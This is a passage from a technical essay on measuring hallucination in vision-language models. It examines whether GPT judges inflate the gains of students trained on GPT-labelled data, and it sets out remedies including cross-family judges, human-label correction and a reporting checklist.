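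These differences complicate a swap from GPT to Claude. The gain may change because Claude relies more on the image, even if GPT has no preference for its own family's style. Having the judge reason before scoring often, but not always, helps. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's average over all nine tests from 0.815 to 0.858, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.655, below the ordinary version's 0.738.

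### When rewriting gives the wrong answer

Even a careful rewriter adds its own style. If Qwen rewrites every answer and the judge favors Qwen's phrasing, scores may rise for both versions of the student, and they'll rise more for the version whose original style the judge rated lower. Repeating the test with a rewriter from another model family helps detect this. If the gain shrinks with only one of the rewriters, the rewriter is a more likely cause of the shrinkage than the student's style.

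A rewriter can easily drop hedges because they look like style. "The sign appears to read Main Street" is a weaker claim than "The sign reads Main Street", and a judge could reasonably accept one and reject the other. A rewriter that can't see the image may also change facts. If a response describes a banana as blue, a language model may change it to yellow because bananas usually are, which removes a hallucination if the banana in the image is yellow and creates one if it is blue.

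It also helps to run the test in reverse, by rewriting the untrained student's answers in the trained student's style without changing their claims. If this alone raises the score by 0.1, the style adds about 0.1 to that judge's scores. This estimate doesn't require removing every trace of style from an answer, but the rewriter can still make the same mistakes with hedges and facts.

Some changes that look stylistic are real improvements. Suppose the untrained student describes a man at an airport and adds that he is probably on a business trip, while the trained student describes only the man and the airport. The trained student's answer is shorter, but it also makes one fewer unsupported guess, which is the purpose of hallucination training. A rewriter told to remove speculative language would delete the guess from the first answer, making the two nearly identical and hiding the improvement.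 The rewriter therefore has to treat guesses as claims and keep them.

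## Rescoring with human labels and object lists

Rewriting tests and judge swaps still rely on a model to decide whether an answer is true. People can decide instead, or a program can compare the answer with a list of what the image contains. If either method shows the same gain as a GPT judge, that judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the gain. But several evaluators that look independent use a GPT model for part of the evaluation.

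A GPT model that only picks out the objects or claims in an answer may miss some, but it doesn't decide which ones are true. The risk of circular scoring is greater when the model writes the reference description or gives the verdict, because it may then repeat the labeller's mistakes.

### Human labels

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had people label the MMHal-Bench hallucinations because GPT-4's written account of each image was incomplete. They used GPT-4 only to score how informative the answers were.

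Later scores suggest that this was a sensible decision. People had found hallucinations in 52.1% of answers from both Qwen-VL-Chat and RLHF-V. In the RLAIF-V paper's results table, the GPT-4 rates for these models were 38.5% and 51.0%. For LLaVA-RLHF and GPT-4V, the GPT-4 rate was only about three points below the human one. New answers may explain some of these gaps. Still, a judge that underestimates one model's rate by nearly 14 points and another's by about one can create or hide a gain without any family link.

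RLHF-V also introduced MHumanEval, which adds 50 image descriptions to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. Annotators marked each false segment and recorded whether it concerned an object, a position, a number or something else. Marking specific words as false depends less on an annotator's taste than giving an overall rating does, though annotators can still miss a small error in a fluent answer.

### Object lists and yes-or-no questions

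Object HalBench has a student model describe 300 COCO photographs and compares the objects it mentions with the photographs' human labels. It reports the share of descriptions that contain an invented object and the share of object mentions that are invented.

ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description. Yu and colleagues chose it over exact word matching because it found objects more accurately. It sees neither the photograph nor the labels and is told to assume the answer is correct, so it cannot judge hallucinations leniently. It could inflate the gain of a GPT-labelled student only if it missed more invented objects in GPT-like prose than in other prose. Repeating the extraction with an unrelated model would be an easy way to test this. GPT-4 also wrote four of the benchmark's eight prompts, but this matters less because every student gets the same ones.

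The bigger weakness is that Object HalBench checks only common objects. A description with the wrong colours, counts and positions can get a perfect score. This helps explain why the LRV-trained model did far better than LLaVA when scored against object labels but no better when scored by human annotators. The LRV model also gives short answers, which leave fewer chances to name an absent object.

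AMBER avoids language models in the scoring altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, had people annotate 1,004 images with the visible objects, their attributes, which objects touch, and absent objects that a model might plausibly imagine. For image descriptions, a standard language toolkit extracts the nouns, and a program keeps those that appear anywhere in the benchmark's list of objects. If $R$ is the set of objects left and $A$ is the set that annotators saw in the image, the two main measures are

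$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Suppose a room contains a dog, a sofa, a carpet and a lamp, and the student mentions a dog, a sofa and a cat. CHAIR is 1/3 because one of the three mentioned objects is invented, Cover is 2/4, and the description counts as hallucinated. If the student mentions only the dog, CHAIR falls to 0, but Cover also falls, to 1/4. Reporting both scores shows when a student has reduced hallucination by saying less. However, AMBER doesn't count an invented object that isn't on its list.

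AMBER's other half consists of yes-or-no questions built from templates, such as whether two objects are in direct contact. Nobody has to interpret the answers, and a student can't gain points through tone or detail. But these questions may not predict how a student behaves when it writes freely. In the RLAIF-V results, POVID raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 73.5% to 82.9%, nearly three times RLAIF-V's improvement. Yet people found no fewer hallucinations in POVID's open-ended answers. AMBER's questions about whether an object is present all ask about objects that are not in the image, so a student can do well on them just by learning to say "no" more often.

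### Claim checkers

A claim checker covers more than objects without needing a reference for each image. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, used a procedure with three steps:

1. ChatGPT separates the parts of an answer that describe the image from those that interpret it.
2. ChatGPT splits the descriptive parts into small claims, such as that there is a car or that the car is red.
3. LLaVA-1.5 looks at the image and decides whether it supports each claim.

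The score is the share of claims that LLaVA-1.5 accepts. The score does not penalize omissions, so Jing and colleagues recommend also reporting answer length.

On about 180 answers from two models, FaithScore's correlation with human judgement was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR. That supports checking attributes and relations as well as objects. But the human annotators, like FaithScore, started from ChatGPT's list of claims. They could correct the list, but any claim that ChatGPT left out and they failed to notice would be missing from both the human score and FaithScore.

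In the first step, ChatGPT's separation of descriptive from interpretive text matched the human classification 91% of the time, but text classed as interpretive is never checked against the image. If a student model learned from GPT-4V to present guesses as interpretation, those guesses could therefore go unchecked.

Using LLaVA-1.5 as a judge is a greater concern for this comparison, because HA-DPO, POVID and RLAIF-V 7B all started from it. If LLaVA-1.5 tends to report a knife on every kitchen counter, it may mark the same mistake as correct in models trained from it. Replacing it with mPLUG, a model from 2022, would reduce accuracy only slightly, since LLaVA-1.5 judged 85.1% of claims correctly and mPLUG 84.4%. mPLUG is older than GPT-4, so it can't have been trained on GPT-4's text.

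| Evaluator | What decides whether a statement is true | What a GPT model still does |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on MMHal-Bench | Annotators | Nothing |
| Object HalBench | Human-made object labels | Extracts objects and wrote half the prompts |
| AMBER | Human-made annotations | Nothing |
| FaithScore | LLaVA-1.5, with the image | Selects and splits the claims |
| RefoMB | GPT-4, with a written description | Drafted the description, wrote the competing answer and gives the verdict |

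### Silkie and RLAIF-V under three evaluators

The RLAIF-V paper, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, gives GPT-4's scores, human labels and object-list scores for the same student models. We can therefore compare Silkie, trained on feedback from GPT-4V, with RLAIF-V 7B, trained on feedback from LLaVA-NeXT. The figures are the percentages of answers that contain a hallucination, before and after training.

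| Evaluator | Qwen-VL-Chat → Silkie | LLaVA 1.5 7B → RLAIF-V 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on MMHal-Bench | 38.5 → 32.3 | 63.5 → 32.3 |
| People on MHumanEval | 61.0 → 54.1 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
| Object HalBench | 40.4 → 27.1 | 54.5 → 10.5 |

GPT-4 measured a fall of 6.2 percentage points for Silkie, and people measured 6.9. For RLAIF-V 7B, GPT-4 measured a fall of 31.2 points and people measured 22.6. In percentage points, then, GPT-4's gain exceeded the human one only for RLAIF-V 7B, the opposite of what we would expect if GPT-4 favoured students trained on GPT-4V's labels, such as Silkie.

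The two students started from different rates, so it also helps to compare relative falls. Silkie's rate fell by 16% when GPT-4 scored it and 11% when people did. For RLAIF-V 7B, the falls were 49% and 34%. The relative fall under GPT-4 scoring was about 1.4 times the human-scored one for Silkie and 1.5 times for RLAIF-V 7B. Neither the absolute nor the relative falls show clear extra inflation for the GPT-labelled student.

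Both students also improved on Object HalBench, but the 81% relative fall for RLAIF-V 7B probably overstates its general improvement, because Yu and colleagues trained it partly on descriptions of COCO images, the same kind of task that Object HalBench uses.

This is weak evidence against circular inflation, mainly because GPT-4 and the human annotators didn't score the same set of questions. The annotators labelled the 96 MMHal-Bench questions plus the 50 long descriptions. They found ten fewer hallucinated answers with Silkie (79 out of 146, down from 89), but the total doesn't show which set the improvement came from. If it all came from the 96 questions, the human-labelled hallucination rate there fell by 10.4 points, more than GPT-4 measured. If it all came from the long descriptions, the annotators found no net improvement on the questions GPT-4 scored, and none of GPT-4's gain had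 human support. Separate human totals for the 96 questions would show which is closer to the truth.

The samples are also small. Silkie's gain under GPT-4 scoring is six answers, from 37 to 31. By a rough calculation that ignores the pairing of questions, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points for that gain and about 11 for the gain under human labels. Neither gain is clearly different from zero, so we can learn very little from a difference of less than a point between them.

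The human baseline may also be older than the score for Silkie. Qwen-VL-Chat's 61.0% matches its figure in the 2023 RLHF-V paper, so Yu and colleagues probably reused it. Even slightly stricter or looser human labelling could noticeably change the 6.9-point gain.

Other published figures show a smaller gain for Silkie. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 hallucination rates of 43% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 41% for Silkie, taken from another paper. On AMBER, which involves no GPT model, it lists a fall in hallucinated descriptions from 31.0% to 29.0% and a rise in coverage of the objects in the image from 53.2% to 55.8%. Silkie therefore didn't lower its rate by mentioning less, but a two-point fall over about 1,000 images could be chance.

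Finally, RLAIF-V 7B is an imperfect control. It started from a different model, and its labeller was very likely trained on data written by GPT-4. If that inflated RLAIF-V's score under GPT-4, any inflation in Silkie's score would be harder to see.

### Other students in the same table

Comparisons with other controls in the same results table lead to different conclusions. This table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced the hallucination rate, so a negative number means more hallucination.

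| Method | Source of labels | GPT-4 | People | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | GPT-4V | 6.2 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| POVID | GPT-4V | 7.3 | −0.7 | 6.4 |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT | 31.2 | 22.6 | 44.0 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | The student itself | 4.2 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| VCD | None | 9.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| OPERA | None | 9.3 | 4.1 | 9.4 |

RLAIF-V 12B labelled its own training data. Its link to GPT-4 is less direct than Silkie's and comes through its underlying language model, Zephyr, which was trained on preference data that GPT-4 had rated. The improvement measured by GPT-4 was only a quarter of that measured by people, compared with 90% for Silkie. With the 12B student as the control, Silkie's score does look inflated. But this conclusion depends on which of the two RLAIF-V students we use as the control, and neither has the same base model as Silkie.

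POVID, whose training text came from GPT models, looks like a clear case of circular inflation. After POVID training, the number of hallucinated answers fell by seven when GPT-4 scored them but rose by one when people did. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) also reports almost no change using a GPT-4o judge with access to the image, with rates of 58% before training and 57% after.

But a preference for GPT-labelled students can't explain the same pattern in VCD, which has no labeller. Like OPERA, VCD leaves the model's weights alone and changes how the model chooses each word. GPT-4 scoring showed a 9.3-point improvement for VCD where human scoring showed none.

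An unusually high base score might have inflated the gains measured with GPT-4. Every method in the table except Silkie and RLAIF-V 12B starts from LLaVA 1.5 7B, to which GPT-4 gave a hallucination rate of 63.5%. GPT-4 gave the same model 57% when Wang and colleagues ran it for *mDPO*. From a 57% base, POVID's gain shrinks to about one point, VCD's to three and RLAIF-V 7B's to 25, close to the 22.6 that people found. HA-DPO would come out worse than its base under GPT-4, even though people saw a large improvement. Combining scores from two papers isn't a sound way to measure a gain, but it shows how much these comparisons depend on a single number.

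GPT-4V also has a lower hallucination rate than RLAIF-V 12B when GPT-4 does the scoring (28.1% against 32.3%), but a higher one when people do (45.9% against 35.6%). GPT-4 favoring its own model family would produce this reversal, but so could the choice of questions. The human labels from the RLHF-V paper imply that GPT-4V hallucinated in 30 of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers and 37 of the 50 long descriptions, so including the descriptions raises its human-scored rate considerably.

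Yu and colleagues also trained LLaVA 1.5 on VLFeedback, which removes the difference in base models, but they reported only Object HalBench and AMBER results for that comparison. Without a GPT-4 score, the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 favoured the GPT-labelled student.

### RefoMB's separate scores for trust and overall quality

RefoMB uses GPT models at almost every stage, yet Silkie's results on it were mixed. GPT-4 compares the student's answer with GPT-4V's and decides which is more trustworthy and which is better overall. Silkie's trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V was 38.9%, down from 40.9% for Qwen-VL-Chat, but its overall win rate rose from 17.7% to 21.2%. RLAIF-V 7B improved on both, from 36.9% to 47.2% for trustworthiness and from 16.2% to 22.5% overall.

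Silkie's trustworthiness did not rise, as it should have if GPT-4 gave higher scores to anything resembling GPT-4V's output. The result fits a narrower explanation, that training on GPT-4V's ratings made the answers score higher with GPT-4 without making them more accurate. This could easily happen because those ratings averaged helpfulness with faithfulness. The higher scores could also be legitimate if Silkie's answers were more useful.

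The scores by type of question are consistent with either reading. Trustworthiness fell most, from 44.7% to 28.9%, on questions about a picture's general style, atmosphere or scene, while Silkie's overall win rate on them rose from 18.4% to 26.3%. But there are only 19 such questions, and across all 99 the drop in trustworthiness amounts to two comparisons. Such figures are unstable. RLAIF-V 7B, for example, gained 6.3 points overall on these 99 questions but only 2.7 on a separate set of 261.

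Yu and colleagues gave RefoMB's judge a description drafted by GPT and corrected by humans, instead of the image, because GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. The main evidence for this choice is that, in the human check described earlier, people agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts on RefoMB and 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench.

That difference is probably too large to be chance, but it measures how reliable the verdicts are in general, not whether they show family preference. Silkie wasn't among the six models whose answers were checked, and four wrong verdicts could still all favour the same side. The annotators also marked each existing verdict as right or wrong instead of first making their own choice, which may have raised agreement on both benchmarks. MMHal-Bench was also at a disadvantage because it rates answers separately, and turning those ratings into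 comparisons produced 34 ties, compared with nine on RefoMB.

RefoMB also makes any omission from the reference description more serious, because its instructions to the judge are that the description covers everything in the picture and that anything missing from it counts as a hallucination.

### The same students under GPT-4, object lists and people

Two other papers scored their students in several ways. *mDPO* (Wang and colleagues) trained on 10,000 pairs from Silkie's data, which GPT-4V had labelled. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) trained on about 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset, which contains human corrections. Both compared ordinary DPO with a version that also trains the student to prefer an answer more strongly when it sees the right image than a damaged one.

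Each cell gives the percentage of hallucinated answers before training, after DPO and after the new method.

| Student | Labels | GPT-4 on MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | GPT-4V | 58 → 56 → 42 | 43.0 → 44.3 → 27.0 | 64.9 → 58.9 → 37.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | GPT-4V | 57 → 65 → 54 | 54.7 → 49.0 → 35.7 | 34.7 → 34.5 → 24.5 |
| Muffin 13B | People | 60.4 → 52.1 → 49.0 | 21.5 → 13.1 → 6.2 | 32.1 → 26.5 → 17.6 |
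| LLaVA 1.6 7B | People | 42.7 → 43.8 → 39.6 | 14.1 → 11.0 → 4.9 | 48.6 → 38.9 → 24.5 |

GPT-4's scores don't consistently favour the GPT-labelled students here. After ordinary DPO on GPT-4V's labels, LLaVA 1.5 did eight points worse when scored by GPT-4 but nearly six points better on Object HalBench. Circular inflation would produce the opposite pattern. With human-corrected data, Muffin's GPT-4 score clearly improved and LLaVA 1.6's worsened slightly, though both students improved on both object-based benchmarks.

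Some of the object-based gains come from the models saying less. The new methods lowered Bunny's coverage on AMBER from 75.6% to 67.4% and LLaVA 1.6's from 61.0% to 57.8%. A judge that also rewards informative answers would reasonably give less credit for that part of the gains.

Both teams also asked people to compare the new method with ordinary DPO on MMHal-Bench, Fu and colleagues for the same reason as the RLHF-V team. Their experts rated the two LLaVA 1.6 students equal on 63.5% of questions and preferred CHiP on 24%, which leaves 12.5% for DPO. The paper also gives 31.6% for CHiP's wins, which doesn't fit the other figures. At 24%, CHiP won 23 comparisons and lost 12, so people favored the same method as GPT-4, but the result could still be due to chance. For Bunny, people rated mDPO's answer as good as or better than DPO's on 89% of questions.

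These human comparisons support the new training methods, but they don't measure score inflation, because in each case both students learned from the same labels and nobody compared them with the untrained model.

More recent work has kept the GPT judges and added other checks. *DA-DPO* uses Object HalBench and AMBER alongside GPT-4. In *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025), GPT-4 labeled the training answers correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones. The paper tested the trained student on MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4 usually judges, and also on Object HalBench. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* used open models to produce its training pairs but relied on GPT-4o for its additional checks. GPT-4o compared the original and corrected answers, and the paper also used the version of MMHal-Bench in which GPT-4o sees the image. Those checks may correct a text-only judge's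 mistakes, but they can't reveal a preference that GPT models share.

In *mDPO*, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny on the same GPT-4V-labelled pairs with all the images removed. Its MMHal-Bench score was about the same as after ordinary DPO with the images, or slightly higher. The rise from 2.11 to 2.28 under ordinary DPO therefore may not have required Bunny to connect GPT-4V's preferences with the pictures. Bunny may have learned wording that GPT-4 scores highly, or a useful general habit such as making fewer guesses. Human labels on the answers of the untrained model and both trained versions would help distinguish these explanations.

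## Keeping labeller and judge independent in new work

A team planning a new training run can avoid many of these problems because it can still choose the labeller and the judge, and decide what the labeller contributes and which results to report. A sensible default is a labeller that only chooses between the student's own answers, a judge that sees the image and comes from another model family, and human labels on a random sample of answers from before and after training.

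The labeller and the judge only need to be independent of each other, so one of them can be a GPT model. A team that wants to compare its MMHal-Bench scores with older ones needs a GPT judge and should choose a labeller from another model family. A team that has already paid for GPT labels can keep them and use a judge from another family.

In the text experiments, training on the labeller's own writing caused more than four times as much leakage as training on its rankings. RLAIF-V shows how to get useful rankings for a VLM without putting any of the labeller's words into the training pairs.

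### How RLAIF-V builds its training pairs

Suppose the student sees the photograph of bare toast and has to describe it. One of its answers is that there is a slice of toast with nothing on it. Another is that there is a slice of toast with strawberry jam, on a white plate that isn't in the picture. (Both answers are invented.) Yu and colleagues would turn them into training data as follows:

1. The student answers the same question several times, with the same settings but different random seeds. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in content.
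2. A small text model splits each answer into factual claims, leaving out opinions. The second answer yields three claims, about the toast, the jam and the plate.
3. The text model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is strawberry jam on the toast. The labeller looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no".
4. A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes". An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so the first answer gets 0 and the second gets −2.
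5. Two answers with different scores form a pair, and the higher-scoring one is the chosen answer. The team keeps at most two random pairs per question and drops pairs whose chosen answer is too short.
6. The student trains on the pairs with DPO. The updated student then answers new questions, and the process starts again.

Yu and colleagues ran four rounds of 4,000 instructions each. According to their supplement, the text model in steps 2 and 3 is a Llama 3 8B model trained for both tasks on examples from Llama 3 70B, so no GPT model does the splitting.

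Counting rejected claims favours answers that say less. An answer with one false claim out of two beats one with two false claims out of ten. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring by the percentage of rejected claims, which avoids this, but people agreed with 83.3% of the resulting pairs, against 96.7% with counting. The student trained on those pairs also hallucinated in more of its answers in the human evaluation (53.4% against 41.8%). Counting seems the better choice, but a team that uses it should also report how much of each image the student describes.

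Repeating the process gives the student several chances to learn the labeller's quirks, which is another reason not to use the labeller as the judge.

### Evidence for same-style pairs and claim splitting

To test the first step, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on instructions from the RLHF-V dataset. When both answers in each pair came from the student, 10.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object. When they replaced the chosen answers with human-written ones from RLHF-V, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. Training directly on RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs gave 28.5%.

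Yu and colleagues suspect that the human text introduced shallow patterns, which the student learned instead of learning to be truthful. Amirloo and colleagues' reward models seem to have taken the same shortcut, learning to tell edited text from original text. But human-written answers are also unlike anything the student would normally produce, so the experiment doesn't isolate style. It does suggest that a team can keep other writers' wording out of the pairs without losing performance.

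A second experiment compared labelling methods. Here, agreement is the share of pairs in which people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one.

| Labels | Human agreement | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one score for the whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
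| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Without claim splitting, training on LLaVA-NeXT's labels barely improved on the untrained student's rate of 54.5%. The large difference between the first two rows is good evidence that an open model can label well when the questions are small enough.

The comparison with GPT-4V is less reliable. All three agreement rates for the open labellers are multiples of one thirtieth, so the sample may have been as small as 30 pairs. In that case, 96.7% and 92.3% differ by about one pair. VLFeedback's pairs also combine answers from different models, and GPT-4V rated helpfulness as well as faithfulness. The lower hallucination rate for LLaVA-NeXT's labels may therefore come from the method rather than the labeller.

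Pairs of this kind can be reused to train other models. Yu and colleagues trained four other VLMs on pairs that OmniLMM had both written and labelled, and those models' hallucination rates fell too. Adding HA-DPO's pairs to RLAIF-V's reduced hallucination further, but doing this also brings GPT-4-corrected text back into the training data.

### How much GPT text LLaVA-NeXT learned from

RLAIF-V's open labeller, LLaVA-NeXT, isn't independent of GPT-4, because some of its training data came from GPT-4V. The LLaVA team (2024) lists two existing collections of GPT-4V data, LAION-GPT-V and ShareGPT-4V, among the 760,000 samples used for instruction tuning. *ShareGPT4V* describes its part as 100,000 detailed captions by GPT-4V, averaging 942 characters. The LLaVA team also had GPT-4V answer 15,000 real requests from users of its online demo.

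The labeller's language model adds a second link. Yu and colleagues used the version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B. Nous Research trained that language model on a million entries of "primarily GPT-4 generated data", according to its model card, *Nous Hermes 2*. Together, these sources document RLAIF-V 7B's inheritance link, which was previously only probable. Outsiders still can't examine all the data, because *LLaVA-NeXT-Data*, a public copy of the training mixture, omits the 15,000 user requests over licensing and policy concerns.

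The method still blocks the most direct way for GPT-4's style to reach the student. LLaVA-NeXT answers yes or no about one claim at a time, so its answers are unlikely to reward a description's tone or organisation. The main remaining risk is that LLaVA-NeXT and a GPT judge could miss the same errors.

A labeller that only has to answer yes or no doesn't need to write well, so more models could do the job. mPLUG, the 2022 model that did nearly as well as LLaVA-1.5 at checking claims for FaithScore, is older than GPT-4 and could be tried. It isn't known whether it would produce equally good students. As a cheap first test, people could check a few hundred of the labeller's answers.

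Letting the student label its own answers, as RLAIF-V 12B does, also avoids copying a GPT model's preferences. The student will label some of its own mistakes as correct, so training won't remove them. But a judge with no link to the student can still detect those mistakes, so they limit the real improvement without inflating the score.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Even an unrelated judge makes mistakes, and some of them may favour the trained student. People can measure these mistakes on a random sample of answers, and the team can then correct the judge's average on the full set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, which makes no assumptions about how the automatic scorer works. For a hallucination rate, the estimate is

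$$\hat\theta = \bar J_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar H_{\text{sample}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

where $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate on all the answers, and $\bar H_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar J_{\text{sample}}$ are the human and judge rates on the labelled sample.

Suppose the judge flags hallucinations in 30% of a trained student's 1,000 answers. On 100 randomly chosen answers, the judge flags 28% and people flag 36%. The judge's rate is eight points too low on the sample, so adding eight points to 30% gives a corrected estimate of 38%. The table adds invented figures for the same student before training.

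| | Judge, all answers | Judge, sample | People, sample | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| After training | 30% | 28% | 36% | 38% |

The improvement is 10 points by the judge's scores but only 4 after correction. If the team had labelled only the trained student's answers and added eight points to both rates, the rates would have been 48% and 38%, still 10 points apart. Adding the same correction to both versions leaves the gain unchanged, so each version needs its own labelled sample.

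The corrected gain excludes every kind of judge error that people can detect, including a general preference for detail, so the six points that disappear are not all circular inflation. To find out how much of that drop depends on the labeller and judge sharing a model family, the team still has to compare the judge with an unrelated one.

**How many labels to collect.** Suppose the judge missed 10 of the hallucinated answers in the after-training sample and wrongly flagged two good ones. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin of error for the corrected 38% is about 7 points, compared with 9 for the human labels alone. If the judge had missed 24 and wrongly flagged 16, the difference between the two rates would still be eight points, but the margin would be about 13, so the team would have done better to use the human labels alone.

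*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying both judge terms by a weight $\lambda$, which it chooses from the data. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the one above, and at $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, so a poor judge mostly makes the estimate less precise.

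Estimating a gain takes more labels than estimating a single rate. If the judge had missed four hallucinations and wrongly flagged two good answers before training, the 4-point corrected gain would have a margin of error of about 9 points, too wide to rule out either no improvement or the full 10 points. With 400 labels for each version, the margin would be about 6 points. MMHal-Bench is small enough for people to label every answer.

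**Why an old correction may not fit a new student.** Another method promises to save labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true share of correct answers as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share that the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and $q_0$ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. This can work for a new student if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Circular inflation violates exactly that assumption, because a related judge may be more likely to accept a false answer if it resembles the labeller's preferred text.

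*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of large errors by an LLM judge scoring text models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Correcting each model separately with the *PPI++* method put Gemma 14.9 points ahead (95% interval 5.9 to 23.7), which ranks the models correctly but still overstates the gap.

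The judge in that example, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures this with Youden's $J$, defined as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right from wrong and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Before trusting a corrected gain, a team should calculate $J$ separately for the student's answers before and after training. A large difference would show that the same correction can't be used for both versions of the student.

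Calibrating a judge on several groups of answers has a similar limit. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method may not protect groups absent from the calibration data. A judge calibrated on earlier students could therefore favour a student whose answers have a new style.

### Prompts and calibration against leakage

Changing the judge's instructions doesn't seem to remove leakage, though it would be cheaper than collecting labels. Li, Sun and colleagues tested four other remedies in the text experiment where paraphrasing failed to reduce the judge's error bias. Without any remedy, the bias toward students of GPT-4 was 17.8.

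Explicitly warning the judge against self-preference left it at 18.3. Having the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict lowered it to 15.6. These changes are small enough that they may not reflect a real effect.

Two other methods used separate examples to estimate the judge's bias, then adjusted its verdicts. Auto-calibration applied one overall adjustment and left a bias of 20.7, which was higher than with no adjustment. Contextual calibration estimated the bias from examples similar to each case and reduced it to 7.3. Auto-calibration may have done worse because a single adjustment can't fit a bias that varies so much between types of question.

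Contextual calibration is therefore worth trying on VLMs, where the similar examples might be other counting questions or other long descriptions. But even in text it left about 40% of the error bias, and it needs a suitable set of examples for each kind of question. A team that needs only the average gain can use the human-label correction instead.

### A minimum report and what it costs

The table below lists the minimum a paper should report, with entries from the invented example. Most of the entries on judge error follow Fiedler's checklist, under which authors should also weaken their claims if the judge proves unreliable.

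| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Labeller | Exact version; learned partly from GPT-4V captions; sources checked on December 1, 2026 |
| Labeller's contribution | Yes or no on single claims; the student wrote both answers in every pair |
| Judges | A GPT model and an unrelated model, with exact versions; both see the image |
| Hallucination rate, GPT judge | 40% before training, 30% after |
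| Hallucination rate, unrelated judge | 41% before, 35% after |
| Human labels | 100 random answers from each version; annotators didn't know which version wrote them |
| Corrected rate for the GPT judge | 42% before, 38% after; gain of 4 points (95% interval −5 to 13) |
| Hallucinated answers the GPT judge caught | 39 of 43 before, 26 of 36 after |
| Good answers the GPT judge wrongly flagged | 2 of 57 before, 2 of 64 after |
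| Average length and objects covered | 24 words and 53% before, 23 words and 52% after |
| Replies without a usable rating | 3 before, 4 after |

In this example, the judge caught 91% of hallucinated answers before training but only 72% afterwards. That drop is more informative about the doubtful gain than any single score, and readers couldn't see it if the paper reported only the judge's overall agreement with people. The team should also publish the saved answers so that others can score them with another judge later.

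Scoring takes little compute. A crossed check with three model families covers four models, the untrained model and one student for each family. With 96 questions and three judges, that is 96 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 calls, or 3,456 if each judge scores everything three times. A set of 1,000 questions would give much more precise results and needs 12,000 calls for one pass.

Training the extra students takes far more compute. For RLAIF-V 7B, Yu and colleagues needed 48 hours to collect feedback and 6 hours to train, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Two more students on the same recipe would take about four and a half days. A team without the compute for this can still have three judges score its one student before and after training, which takes 576 calls. That would reveal any excess gain under the related judge, but without the control that a second student provides.

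### When one family has the strongest models

If the best labeller and the best judge come from the same family, keeping them independent may mean using a weaker model for one of the two roles. RLAIF-V suggests that a good method can partly make up for a weaker labeller, since LLaVA-NeXT's labels improved greatly when it judged claims one at a time. But with the same method, a student trained on labels from the smaller OmniLMM invented objects more often. GPT-4V might have done best of all, but Yu and colleagues didn't give it the claim-by-claim task in this comparison.

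The objection is weaker for the judge, because human labels can correct a judge's average score later but can't remove a labeller's bias from a trained student. Using a somewhat weaker judge from another family mainly means paying for more human labels. The loss of accuracy may also be small, since judges from three different companies were about equally accurate in the text comparison by Hossain and colleagues.

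If a team can use its strongest model for only one of the two jobs, labelling is usually the better choice. The yes-or-no format limits how much of that model's style the student learns, and a judge from another family can score the result. Human labels are still necessary because strong judges from different companies make many of the same errors. They matter even more if the team has no realistic alternative to using one family for both jobs. In that case, the team should base any claim about reduced hallucination on the human-labelled answers and present the judge's raw gain only as a secondary result.
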